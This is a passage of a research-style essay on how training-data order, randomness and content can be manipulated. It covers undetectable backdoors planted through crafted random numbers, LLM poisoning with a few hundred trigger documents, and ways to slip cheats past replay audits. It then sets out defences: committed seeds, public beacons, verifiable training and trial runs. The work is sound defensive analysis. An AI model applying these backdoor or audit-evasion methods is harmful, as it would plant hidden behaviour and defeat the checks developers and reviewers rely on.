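Training uses random numbers for more than ordering the data. Prabhu and colleagues describe an earlier attack on dropout, in which the attacker made the model less accurate on particular classes by choosing which neurons to switch off. In another attack, someone who knew something about the network's design but nothing about its training data could slow learning or lower accuracy by rearranging or shifting the initial weights.

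The strongest result of this kind is a mathematical proof in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022). It concerns random Fourier features, a simple method that passes each input through a fixed layer of randomly chosen waves and trains only what comes after it. A malicious trainer uses the agreed data and program but draws the random numbers in a specially crafted way. The finished classifier contains a backdoor that lets the trainer change its answer to any input by slightly altering that input. Under a standard cryptographic assumption, no efficient test can find the backdoor, even if the tester has the data, the weights and the random numbers.

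Goldwasser and colleagues proved this for random Fourier features and gave a similar construction for networks with one hidden layer. Their work doesn't show that the same is possible in a large language model, but it does mean that inspecting random numbers afterwards can't always establish that they were drawn honestly. Checking where the numbers came from is safer. The attack also requires the trainer to choose the numbers freely. If a fixed public generator computes all of them from one seed, the trainer can only try different seeds, and would be very unlikely to find one that produces the required hidden structure.

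### Fix everything, then draw

Goldwasser and colleagues suggest three ways to get trustworthy random numbers. The person checking the work can supply them, the trainer can prove that they were sampled correctly, or a group of servers can draw them together, as long as at least one server is honest. For a behaviour forecast, timing also matters. The following procedure combines these ideas with a commitment, which is a published cryptographic fingerprint that changes if anyone alters even one character of the original.

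1. The developer fixes the data, code, hyperparameters, stopping rule and restart rule, and the reviewer fixes the forecast. They publish commitments to all of these. The designer can no longer rearrange the file to suit a known order, the operator can't pick whichever epoch's model they prefer, and the reviewer can't adjust the forecast after the fact.
2. They name a future draw, such as the first number that a certain public randomness beacon publishes after noon the next day. A beacon is a service that publishes new random numbers at regular times. Naming the draw stops the operator from waiting for a convenient number. If the beacon publishes one every minute, an operator who can choose the minute has 1,440 seeds a day to pick from.
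3. Once the number is out, the program combines it with the commitments to compute a master seed. From this it derives separate seeds for the starting parameters, for dropout and for the order of each epoch. Nobody can then honour the public draw for the order while choosing the starting parameters privately. The committed code must also say whether every epoch gets a new order.
4. During training, the program records which examples went into each batch and publishes fingerprints of the saved models. An auditor recomputes the order from the seed and compares it with the record. This exposes an operator who openly skips, repeats or moves examples.
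5. After the record is complete, the auditor selects parts of the run at random and repeats them. This catches an operator who trained in one order and recorded another. If the operator knew the selection earlier, they could behave honestly in just those parts.

The reviewer should add a long random string to the forecast before computing its fingerprint. Otherwise, a designer could compute the fingerprints of likely forecasts, find the one that matches, and learn which prediction to defeat.

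Instead of using a beacon, the parties can generate a random number together. Suppose the designer, the developer and the reviewer each secretly pick a number from 0 to 999 (a real draw would use much longer numbers) and publish a commitment to it. They then reveal the numbers, add them up and keep the last three digits. If at least one of them picked at random, every result is equally likely, whatever the others chose. However, the last person to reveal can work out the result first and refuse to continue. If the others start again, that person gains a second draw, so any refusal has to be recorded and counted against whoever refused.

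A beacon avoids this problem but requires trust in whoever runs it. Dahiya and colleagues recall how the NSA, the US signals-intelligence agency, got a random number generator with a hidden weakness into an official standard, and the security company RSA made it the default in an encryption library. Mixing the beacon's number with numbers from the parties guards against a corrupt beacon and against collusion among the parties, as long as the parties commit to their numbers before the beacon publishes its own.

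An earlier paper, *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023), proposed computing the seed from a fingerprint of every training example and a 32-bit number that the trainer chooses, with no outside draw. The goal was to stop a trainer from inventing a second dataset that would appear to lead to the same model. The design makes sense for that purpose because changing one bit of the data produces an unrelated order, so the trainer can't craft examples to suit the order.

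If the seed is computed from the training data and a 32-bit number, the trainer can still forecast many possible orders and choose among them. The trainer can try all 4.3 billion values of the number, which Choi and colleagues included so that honest trainers could run several experiments. Removing the number would not be enough, since a designer could add a space to one document, compute the new order, and repeat this until a useful order came up. The seed has to include something that nobody could know when the data was fixed.

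### Checking that the run followed the order

The idea of checking a training run by repeating parts of it comes from proof-of-learning, which researchers proposed in 2021 as a way for developers to prove that they had trained a model themselves. The developer saves the model at intervals and lists the batches used in between, and a verifier repeats the training between some of the saved copies. The results rarely match exactly because rounding differs slightly between machines, so the verifier accepts results that are close enough.

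Forgers can exploit that tolerance. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *"Adversarial Examples" for Proof-of-Learning*, altered data points until training on them seemed to turn one invented intermediate model into the next. This produced valid-looking records with much less computation than honest training. *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (2022) identified further weaknesses, and *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) reports that fixing them properly will require a better understanding of optimisation. Committing to the data before the draw should stop the 2021 attack, because the forger can't tailor data to models that don't exist yet.

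Choi and colleagues added a test that takes less compute because it needs no retraining. They found that a language model temporarily fits the data it has just trained on better than other data. Their verifier takes a small sample from each stretch of the run and measures how much the loss on those examples fell over that stretch, compared with the loss on unseen text. If the trainer used the stated order, most of the sample should have improved by more than the typical training example. The probability of 70 out of 100 doing so by chance is about 1 in 25,000.

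With 1 percent of the data, these tests added 1.3 percent to the computation needed for training. They can show that an example belonged to a certain stretch of training, but not where in the stretch it came. In the main experiment, which used a GPT-2 model with 124 million parameters, each stretch was 1,000 updates long, which leaves plenty of room for reordering. The effect the tests rely on is also weaker near the end of training, when the learning rate is low, although late examples can strongly influence the model. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that the protocol can't detect small additions of data, including those that plant backdoors. They tested it against individual attacks, not combinations of them.

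Exact replay would remove the need for a tolerance. Computers round after each addition, so the same numbers added in a different order can give slightly different totals, and different types of graphics processor (GPU) add in different orders. Over a long training run, the differences grow until the models give noticeably different predictions. An operator could exploit this by training with the same seed on several types of GPU and keeping the best model.

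Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024), in *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, solved the problem for two fairly small models. The trainer computes with extra precision, rounds after each layer and records the direction of rounding wherever another GPU might round the other way. The auditor copies those choices. This gave identical models on three types of GPU when training an image network with 23 million parameters and when fine-tuning a language model with 117 million. If the two parties disagree, they can find the update where they diverged by comparing fingerprints of the model halfway through the run, then halfway through whichever half contains the first mismatch, and so on. For the image experiment, which had about 78,000 updates, this takes at most 17 comparisons.

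Training took 1.2 to 1.4 times as long, and the auditor had to repeat the whole run. Storage is a bigger problem, because the image network needed at least 91 megabytes of rounding records per update, or about 7 terabytes for the full run.

The records also give a dishonest trainer another choice to exploit. Srivastava and colleagues note that n uncertain roundings allow 2ⁿ different models, from which the trainer could pick. They consider the danger small because such cases are rare and because data order changes the model much more than GPU differences do. But they counted up to about 25 cases per update, or nearly two million over the image run. Coarser rounding may be a better safeguard, since they found that it removed the disagreements altogether in both tasks, which left the trainer no roundings to choose.

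More recent work extends exact replay to larger models. *OPEN-1B* (2026) presents a model whose developers fixed the order of the batches, of the additions inside each GPU and of the communication between machines. Anyone can repeat a single step of the distributed run on ordinary hardware and get a bit-for-bit identical result. The developers also released the data, the code and every intermediate model. *OVIG* (2026) instead compares gradients and allows for differences caused by hardware, on the grounds that exact replay is difficult in training systems built for speed.

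In *Training Witnesses*, Liu and Sharma (2026) record a compact fingerprint of the weights, optimiser state and data at every update, then replay a random 1 percent of the updates while training continues. For a 2-billion-parameter model on two GPUs, this increased training time by at most 19 percent and memory use by at most 11 percent. They detected nearly every data substitution on the scale that earlier research had found effective for poisoning a model.

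Those substitutions were spread evenly over the run, though. An auditor who replays 1 percent of updates is almost certain to catch a cheat that affects 1,000 of them, but has a 90 percent chance of missing one that affects ten, the number of attack batches in the 2021 backdoor experiment. To have a 95 percent chance of catching the smaller cheat, the auditor would have to replay about a quarter of the run. It would take less computation to replay all of the last part, where a few batches can have the most effect, and sample the rest. *ReplayAudit* (2026), a scheme for checking fine-tuning by an outside company, similarly divides the updates into groups using measurements from the run and samples from each group.

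Liu and Sharma's method also depends on a program that runs on the trainer's own machine. They disguise its code and assume that the trainer can't alter or imitate it. This protection is much weaker than the cryptography in the rest of the design, especially against a company with time and money.

In principle, cryptographic proofs can check every update without replay or trust in such a program. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) describes a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces a verifier that a computation was correct without revealing the data. If the trainer skips or reorders an update, the proof fails. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) explains that such systems prove each update separately and can then combine the proofs into one certificate for the whole run. Some proofs that need less computation show only that the finished model reaches a claimed score, so they don't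 verify the training order.

The obstacle is how long the proofs take. Srivastava and colleagues cite a system that took 22 minutes to prove one update on 16 images for an image network with 10 million parameters. At that rate, proving the 156,000 updates of the 2021 CIFAR-10 run would take more than six years. According to Liu and Sharma, a newer system needs less than a second per update for a model of that size, so the whole run would take less than two days. They still consider the system too slow for practical use, and today's language models are thousands of times larger than that network.

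A proof or an exact replay can establish that the operator followed a particular order, but not how many seeds someone tried before choosing it, so the public draw is still needed.

### Abandoned runs

Banning restarts would be impractical, because long training runs can fail without any cheating, such as when hardware breaks or the loss suddenly jumps. But an operator who can abandon a run and draw a new seed can keep doing so until they get an order they like. In the one-parameter example, the best of five draws is about 0.25 on average, and the best of ten is about 0.34. The operator may not have to finish the bad runs. The seed determines the whole order, so they can test that order on a proxy and report a fault if they dislike the result.

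After a hardware failure, the operator should therefore resume from the last saved model with the same seed, so that the failure doesn't change the order. If they have to abandon the run, they should publish its record and take a new number from the beacon. They shouldn't use a formula that computes the second seed from the first, because they could then work out every later seed on the first day, test them all, and keep reporting failures until a good one came up.

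A rule such as restarting whenever the loss passes a certain level also selects among training orders. This is acceptable if the rule was part of the original commitment, because the reviewer can then apply it to trial runs and include its effect in the forecast.

The reviewer also needs to know how many orders the operator drew. If a behaviour appears in a share p of orders and the operator made r draws, the chance that at least one draw produced it is at most r × p. Ten draws raise a risk of one in a thousand to at most 1 percent, which may be tolerable, but the forecast is meaningless if the reviewer doesn't know the number of draws.

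Counting an operator's commitments requires a public register. Without one, the operator could commit to 1,000 copies of a dataset that differ by a comma, wait for a single number from the beacon, and show the reviewer only the copy whose training order suited the operator best, and the reviewer would have no record of the other 999.

The operator could also draw a new number for each epoch, or for every thousand updates in a single-pass run, after committing to the record of the previous part. They would then never know the order far enough ahead to test it on a proxy model. They could still abandon a run because they disliked its progress. If they repeated part of a run after a failure, they would have to reuse the number for that part.

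## What can a data designer still do when the order is random?

A data designer who can't choose the order of the examples still chooses what they contain, how the text inside each one is arranged, and often which stage of training they are used in. Researchers have demonstrated some attacks that use this control, while others are only plausible or speculative.

### Content that works in any order

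The best-demonstrated method is to add harmful examples that work wherever the shuffle puts them. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 language models from scratch with 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents scattered at random through the data. Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then a trigger, then several hundred random tokens, to teach the model to write gibberish after the trigger.

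With 250 poisoned documents, the backdoor worked at every model size from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, but 100 were not enough. The largest models trained on 260 billion tokens, of which the 250 documents made up 0.00016 percent. Success depended on the number of poisoned documents, and the amount of clean data made little difference.

Souly and colleagues also tested whether it matters where the poisoned examples appear. They fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to obey harmful requests that contained a trigger, and put the poisoned examples at the beginning of the training data, at the end, or at random positions throughout.

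| Position of the poisoned examples | Constant learning rate | Falling learning rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Beginning | Mostly ineffective | Mostly ineffective |
| End | Effective with about 100 or more examples | Ineffective |
| Spread at random | Most effective | Most effective |

So the random order was the best one for the attacker, who didn't even need to know the learning-rate schedule. (There was one odd result. In one comparison at a constant learning rate, 20 poisoned examples were enough at the beginning but not at the end. Souly and colleagues suspect that the clean training somehow made the backdoor harder to learn afterwards.)

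Another experiment, by Souly and colleagues, suggests why spreading out the poisoned examples might help. They continued the training of a 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model with a different backdoor, which made it switch from English to German. When they packed more poisoned examples into each batch, the model needed more of them in total, perhaps because it needs a certain number of separate updates on the poison. A shuffle avoids this problem by spreading the poison over many batches.

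Later training on clean data can weaken a backdoor. Further pretraining weakened the German backdoor slowly, while fine-tuning on examples of the correct behaviour was much faster. In GPT-3.5-turbo, 50 to 100 such examples greatly reduced the backdoor, and in Pythia fine-tuning nearly removed it. But these examples directly opposed the planted behaviour by showing the model answering German questions in English. A developer who doesn't know what the designer planted might not include the right examples.

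Added data may also damage a model's overall performance. Li and colleagues, whose ordering attack lowered a digit classifier's accuracy by less than one point, also made poisoned images for it. They gave a copy of the network weights meant to make many of its units inactive, and computed the gradient for one digit. They then adjusted a synthetic image until its gradient pointed in nearly the same direction. They added 200 of these images, all labelled as the same digit, to the 60,000 in MNIST, shuffled everything, and trained a separate network.

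They did this for each of the ten digits with two ways of creating the bad state. In 17 of the 20 cases, accuracy after five epochs was about 86 to 88 percent, compared with about 96 percent without the added images. In the other three, accuracy recovered or never fell.

This is weaker evidence than the size of the drop suggests. Li and colleagues ran each case once and reported no comparison with 200 harmless images, which would also change the shuffle that a given seed produces. The drop is about what one would expect if the network had failed to learn one of the ten digits, since each makes up roughly a tenth of the test images. When the researchers added 2,000 poisoned images covering all ten digits, accuracy was about normal.

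Defenders can inspect the data before training and test the model afterwards. An effect that appears in almost every order should also appear in trial runs, if the testers know what to look for. In *PoisonForge* (2026), a benchmark of attacks on fine-tuning, the success rates had a median standard error of 5.1 percentage points across three random samples of the data. The success rates of a few attacks varied much more, depending on which poisoned examples the sample contained.

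Inspection has limits, though. *Localize-and-Detect* (2026) reports that an attack's success could not be predicted from whether the poisoned responses contained the attacker's target. In one of its experiments, success depended on the learning rate instead, and no attack succeeded at the lowest rate. Its method for auditing the finished model ranked the attacked task among the three most suspicious tasks in all 16 successful attacks, but these attacks involved only one model family and one set of poisoned data.

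Changing the schedule is unlikely to make bad content safe. Fine-tuning on a narrow kind of bad data can make a model misbehave much more broadly, which researchers call emergent misalignment. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) tried different learning schedules on one such dataset and found no strong runs that fitted the data equally well but behaved better overall.

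### Order inside an example

A shuffle moves whole units, such as documents or conversations, so the paragraphs or turns inside each one stay in the order the designer wrote them. The effect of that order depends on whether the program updates the model partway through the unit.

Suppose the program cuts every document into short pieces and trains on them one at a time, in their original order. In the one-parameter example, the designer could write five documents, each with twenty Bs followed by twenty As. At a learning rate of 0.1, w ends at +0.78 no matter how the program shuffles the documents, which is above the 0.5 that the lender considers unfair. If the program shuffled the 200 pieces, w would average 0 over many shuffles. If it put all forty pieces of a document into one batch, their pulls would cancel and w would stay at 0.

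Language models usually train on sequences of fixed length. As *SkyLadder* (2025) describes, the program joins documents, marks the boundaries between them, and cuts off whatever doesn't fit. Within one sequence of L tokens, the loss is

(1/L) Σ −log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁; θ)

where p is the probability that the model gives to the actual next token xₜ. The program uses the same parameters θ for every token in the sequence, so the order inside it is not an order of updates. It decides which text the model can use to predict which other text.

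The designer can therefore influence training by choosing which documents share a sequence. Normally, the model predicts each token from everything earlier in the sequence, including unrelated documents. *Analysing The Impact of Sequence Composition on Language Model Pre-Training* (2024) found that this unrelated text interferes with the model's predictions and makes it perform worse. Putting related documents together improved its ability to learn from examples in a prompt by 11.6 percent and its memory for facts by 9.8 percent. *In-context Pretraining* (2023) likewise groups related documents so that the model can learn from the connections between them.

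These experiments show that grouping documents within sequences affects a model's abilities, but they don't test an attack. A designer could plausibly use the same method to teach an unwanted association. For instance, the designer could repeatedly place loan applications from women just before documents about defaults. Each document would look harmless by itself, and shuffling the finished sequences would leave every pair together.

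Shuffling the documents before joining them prevents this. A second shuffle, after the joined text is cut, scatters the pieces of a long document, which might otherwise go into successive updates. Masking can also stop the model from using one document to predict another, and it significantly improved performance in the experiments on sequence composition.

Shuffling can't remove the order inside a single document or conversation without ruining the data. A designer can write a long conversation in which an assistant refuses at first and gradually gives in. That order is part of the content, so a reviewer has to read the whole conversation. The longer the sequences, the more text stays in the designer's order, and the less a reviewer learns from short samples.

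### Order that arises by itself

Even when training examples come in a random order, a model learns some things before others. In *Let's Agree to Agree*, Hacohen, Choshen and Weinshall (2019) found that different neural networks learn the images in common datasets in a similar order. They did not find this pattern on some synthetic datasets.

Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Language Models Learn and When?*, found a similar regularity in language models with 410 million to 13 billion parameters. They took copies of each model saved during the first trillion tokens of training, tested them on 91 simple tasks, and noted when the model first passed a fixed accuracy on each task. The models learned copying early, then changes such as putting a word in capitals, then grammatical changes, and later translation and harder combinations of tasks. The order in which they learned the tasks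 had an average rank correlation of 0.81 between pairs of models, even though the models had trained on different mixtures of data.

The order had exceptions. Of 76 combined tasks, 22 appeared before at least one of the simpler tasks they were built from. The agreement between models also fell substantially when Liu and colleagues measured each task against the model's own best score instead of a fixed accuracy.

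A data designer might still be able to create a rough curriculum through content alone. The simplest way is probably to make some patterns more common than others. Suppose two patterns each have their own parameter, and every example of a pattern moves its parameter 1 percent of the remaining distance to its target. Each parameter then needs 69 examples to get halfway. If one pattern occurs in half of the examples and the other in one of every 200, the first parameter gets halfway after about 138 steps and the second after about 13,800. Shuffling hardly changes this, because it spreads both patterns through the run.

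A designer could make one pattern common and easy so that the model learns it early and it affects what the model learns from rarer examples. There is good evidence that models learn common, easy patterns first, but using this to plant a chosen behaviour is speculative. Changing how often a pattern appears also gives much less precise control than choosing the position of each example.

This kind of curriculum does not undermine a forecast based on trial runs, because models in those runs should learn skills in the same order. But a small trial model may stop before it reaches the later skills. Developers can also monitor the main run, and Liu and colleagues suggest using their tasks to detect skills that appear too early or too late. Using the model's internal activity, they could predict the learning curves of combined tasks they had left out, accounting for 68 to 84 percent of the variation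 on average. However, monitoring begins only after the run has started, and synthetic data might not produce the usual order.

### Stages and reinforcement learning

A designer can still choose which stage each document belongs to, even if the documents are shuffled within stages. The experiments with mathematical text showed that this choice can change a model's abilities, and it could plausibly change its behaviour too.

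Suppose a designer has 100 As and 100 Bs and assigns 20 of the As to a short final stage. The program shuffles the remaining 180 examples, trains on them, then trains on the 20 As. At a learning rate of 0.1, w ends at about +0.87 with a standard deviation of 0.03, so the shuffle in the first stage hardly matters. Lowering the learning rate in the last stage would weaken the effect, but developers often use a late stage because they want its data to have a strong influence.

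Someone independent of the designer should set both the boundaries between stages and the rule for assigning documents to each stage. If the last stage needs 10,000 mathematical documents, the program can draw them at random from all the suitable ones. The designer can still influence the selection by writing documents that only just meet the rule, so the reviewer should read the final stage more closely than the rest. Trial runs should include every stage, because a forecast for pretraining alone can't account for the effects of later stages.

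Reinforcement learning is harder to randomise in advance, because the model's answer to each task depends on all the earlier updates. Suppose two ways of solving a task would earn the same reward. If the model happens to use one more often early on, training may reinforce that one more often, and the model may then use it even more, so small differences between runs can grow.

A designer who writes the tasks or the scoring rules can affect this process whatever the order. Souly and colleagues recount attacks through content, in which researchers planted backdoors by poisoning the human preferences that developers use to train a reward model, which scores the answers. A designer who doesn't control the order might also be able to write tasks whose early answers reliably steer the later ones, but this is more speculative.

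The developer can fix the tasks and scoring rules beforehand and use the public seed to generate the task order and the random numbers used to sample the model's answers. They can also repeat the reinforcement-learning stage several times from the same starting model to measure how much the results vary. Repeating the stage takes a lot of computing. A reviewer who has only the tasks still can't read most of the text the model will train on.

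### Data that make the outcome depend on the seed

A designer can also choose data that lead to different behaviour in different runs. If a dataset contains evidence for two competing rules, the seed may determine which one a model learns. On ordinary image data, however, average results barely vary between runs. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training* (2023) reports a standard deviation of only 0.16 percentage points in test accuracy across 4,000 image classifiers trained for 64 epochs.

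*Sometimes I am a Tree* (Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis, 2024) showed this with small transformers that turn statements into questions. For "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move", the correct question is "Does my unicorn who doesn't sing move?" A model that moves the first auxiliary verb to the front produces "Doesn't my unicorn who sing does move?" All the questions in the training data fitted both this rule and the correct one. The models also had to copy other sentences, some of which encouraged the correct rule while others encouraged the simpler one.

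When nearly all the copied sentences were of one kind, most models learned the corresponding rule. With a mixture, such as 10 percent of the kind that encourages the simpler rule, the result often depended on the seed. Across 50 seeds, the models that settled on a rule scored close to either 100 or 0 percent on questions that required the correct rule. Others kept switching between the rules during training. All of them had similar training losses and perfect scores on ordinary test questions, so the usual checks would not have revealed the difference.

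A data designer can also change the odds that a model learns a skill by changing the mixture of training data. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, replaced the last layers of a 0.5-billion-parameter language model with random values and trained it further on news articles and multiple-choice questions. They repeated this 80 times for each mixture. With 5 percent multiple-choice questions, most models failed to answer in the right format. With 10 percent, only some succeeded, and above 20 percent, all of them did.

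The two studies make it plausible that a designer could adjust a dataset until an unwanted behaviour appears in a chosen share of runs, though neither study involved an attacker or varied the order alone.

Suppose that 5 percent of training orders produce an unfair credit model. The chance that ten trial runs all produce fair models is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60 percent. The reviewer would need 59 runs for a 95 percent chance of finding at least one unfair model. The designer can't ensure that the main run produces an unfair model, but could wait for one to occur by chance. If twenty developers each train one model on such data, the chance that at least one is unfair is 64 percent.

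Random orders do limit what the designer can gain from this. Suppose the developer rejects the data if any of n trial runs shows the behaviour, and a share p of orders produce it. The chance that the data pass and the main run then shows the behaviour is

p(1 − p)ⁿ

A higher p makes the main run more likely to go wrong but also makes the data less likely to pass the trial runs. With n trial runs, the designer's best choice is p = 1/(n + 1), which gives a 3.5 percent chance of success for ten trial runs and 0.7 percent for fifty. No dataset can do better, as long as the trial runs match the main run and the testers recognise the behaviour. A designer who controlled the order could avoid this limit by submitting data that are harmless in nearly every order and specifying one of the few harmful orders.

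Trial runs on smaller models don't provide this protection. With 10 percent multiple-choice questions, some of the 0.5-billion-parameter models learned the format and others didn't, but all the 1.5-billion-parameter models learned it. A reviewer who tested only the smaller size would have badly misjudged the odds for the larger one. A behaviour that is too difficult for the small models could also appear in some of the large ones.

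When trial runs split into groups, the developer can try to remove the cause. In the experiments with questions, the models reliably learned the correct rule when the copied sentences all encouraged it and had at least 50 different grammatical structures. With 5 to 20 structures, training was unstable. A developer could therefore add clearer and more varied examples of the behaviour they want, then repeat the trial runs. To do that, they have to know which two behaviours are competing, and the runs will look the same on a test that doesn't distinguish between them.
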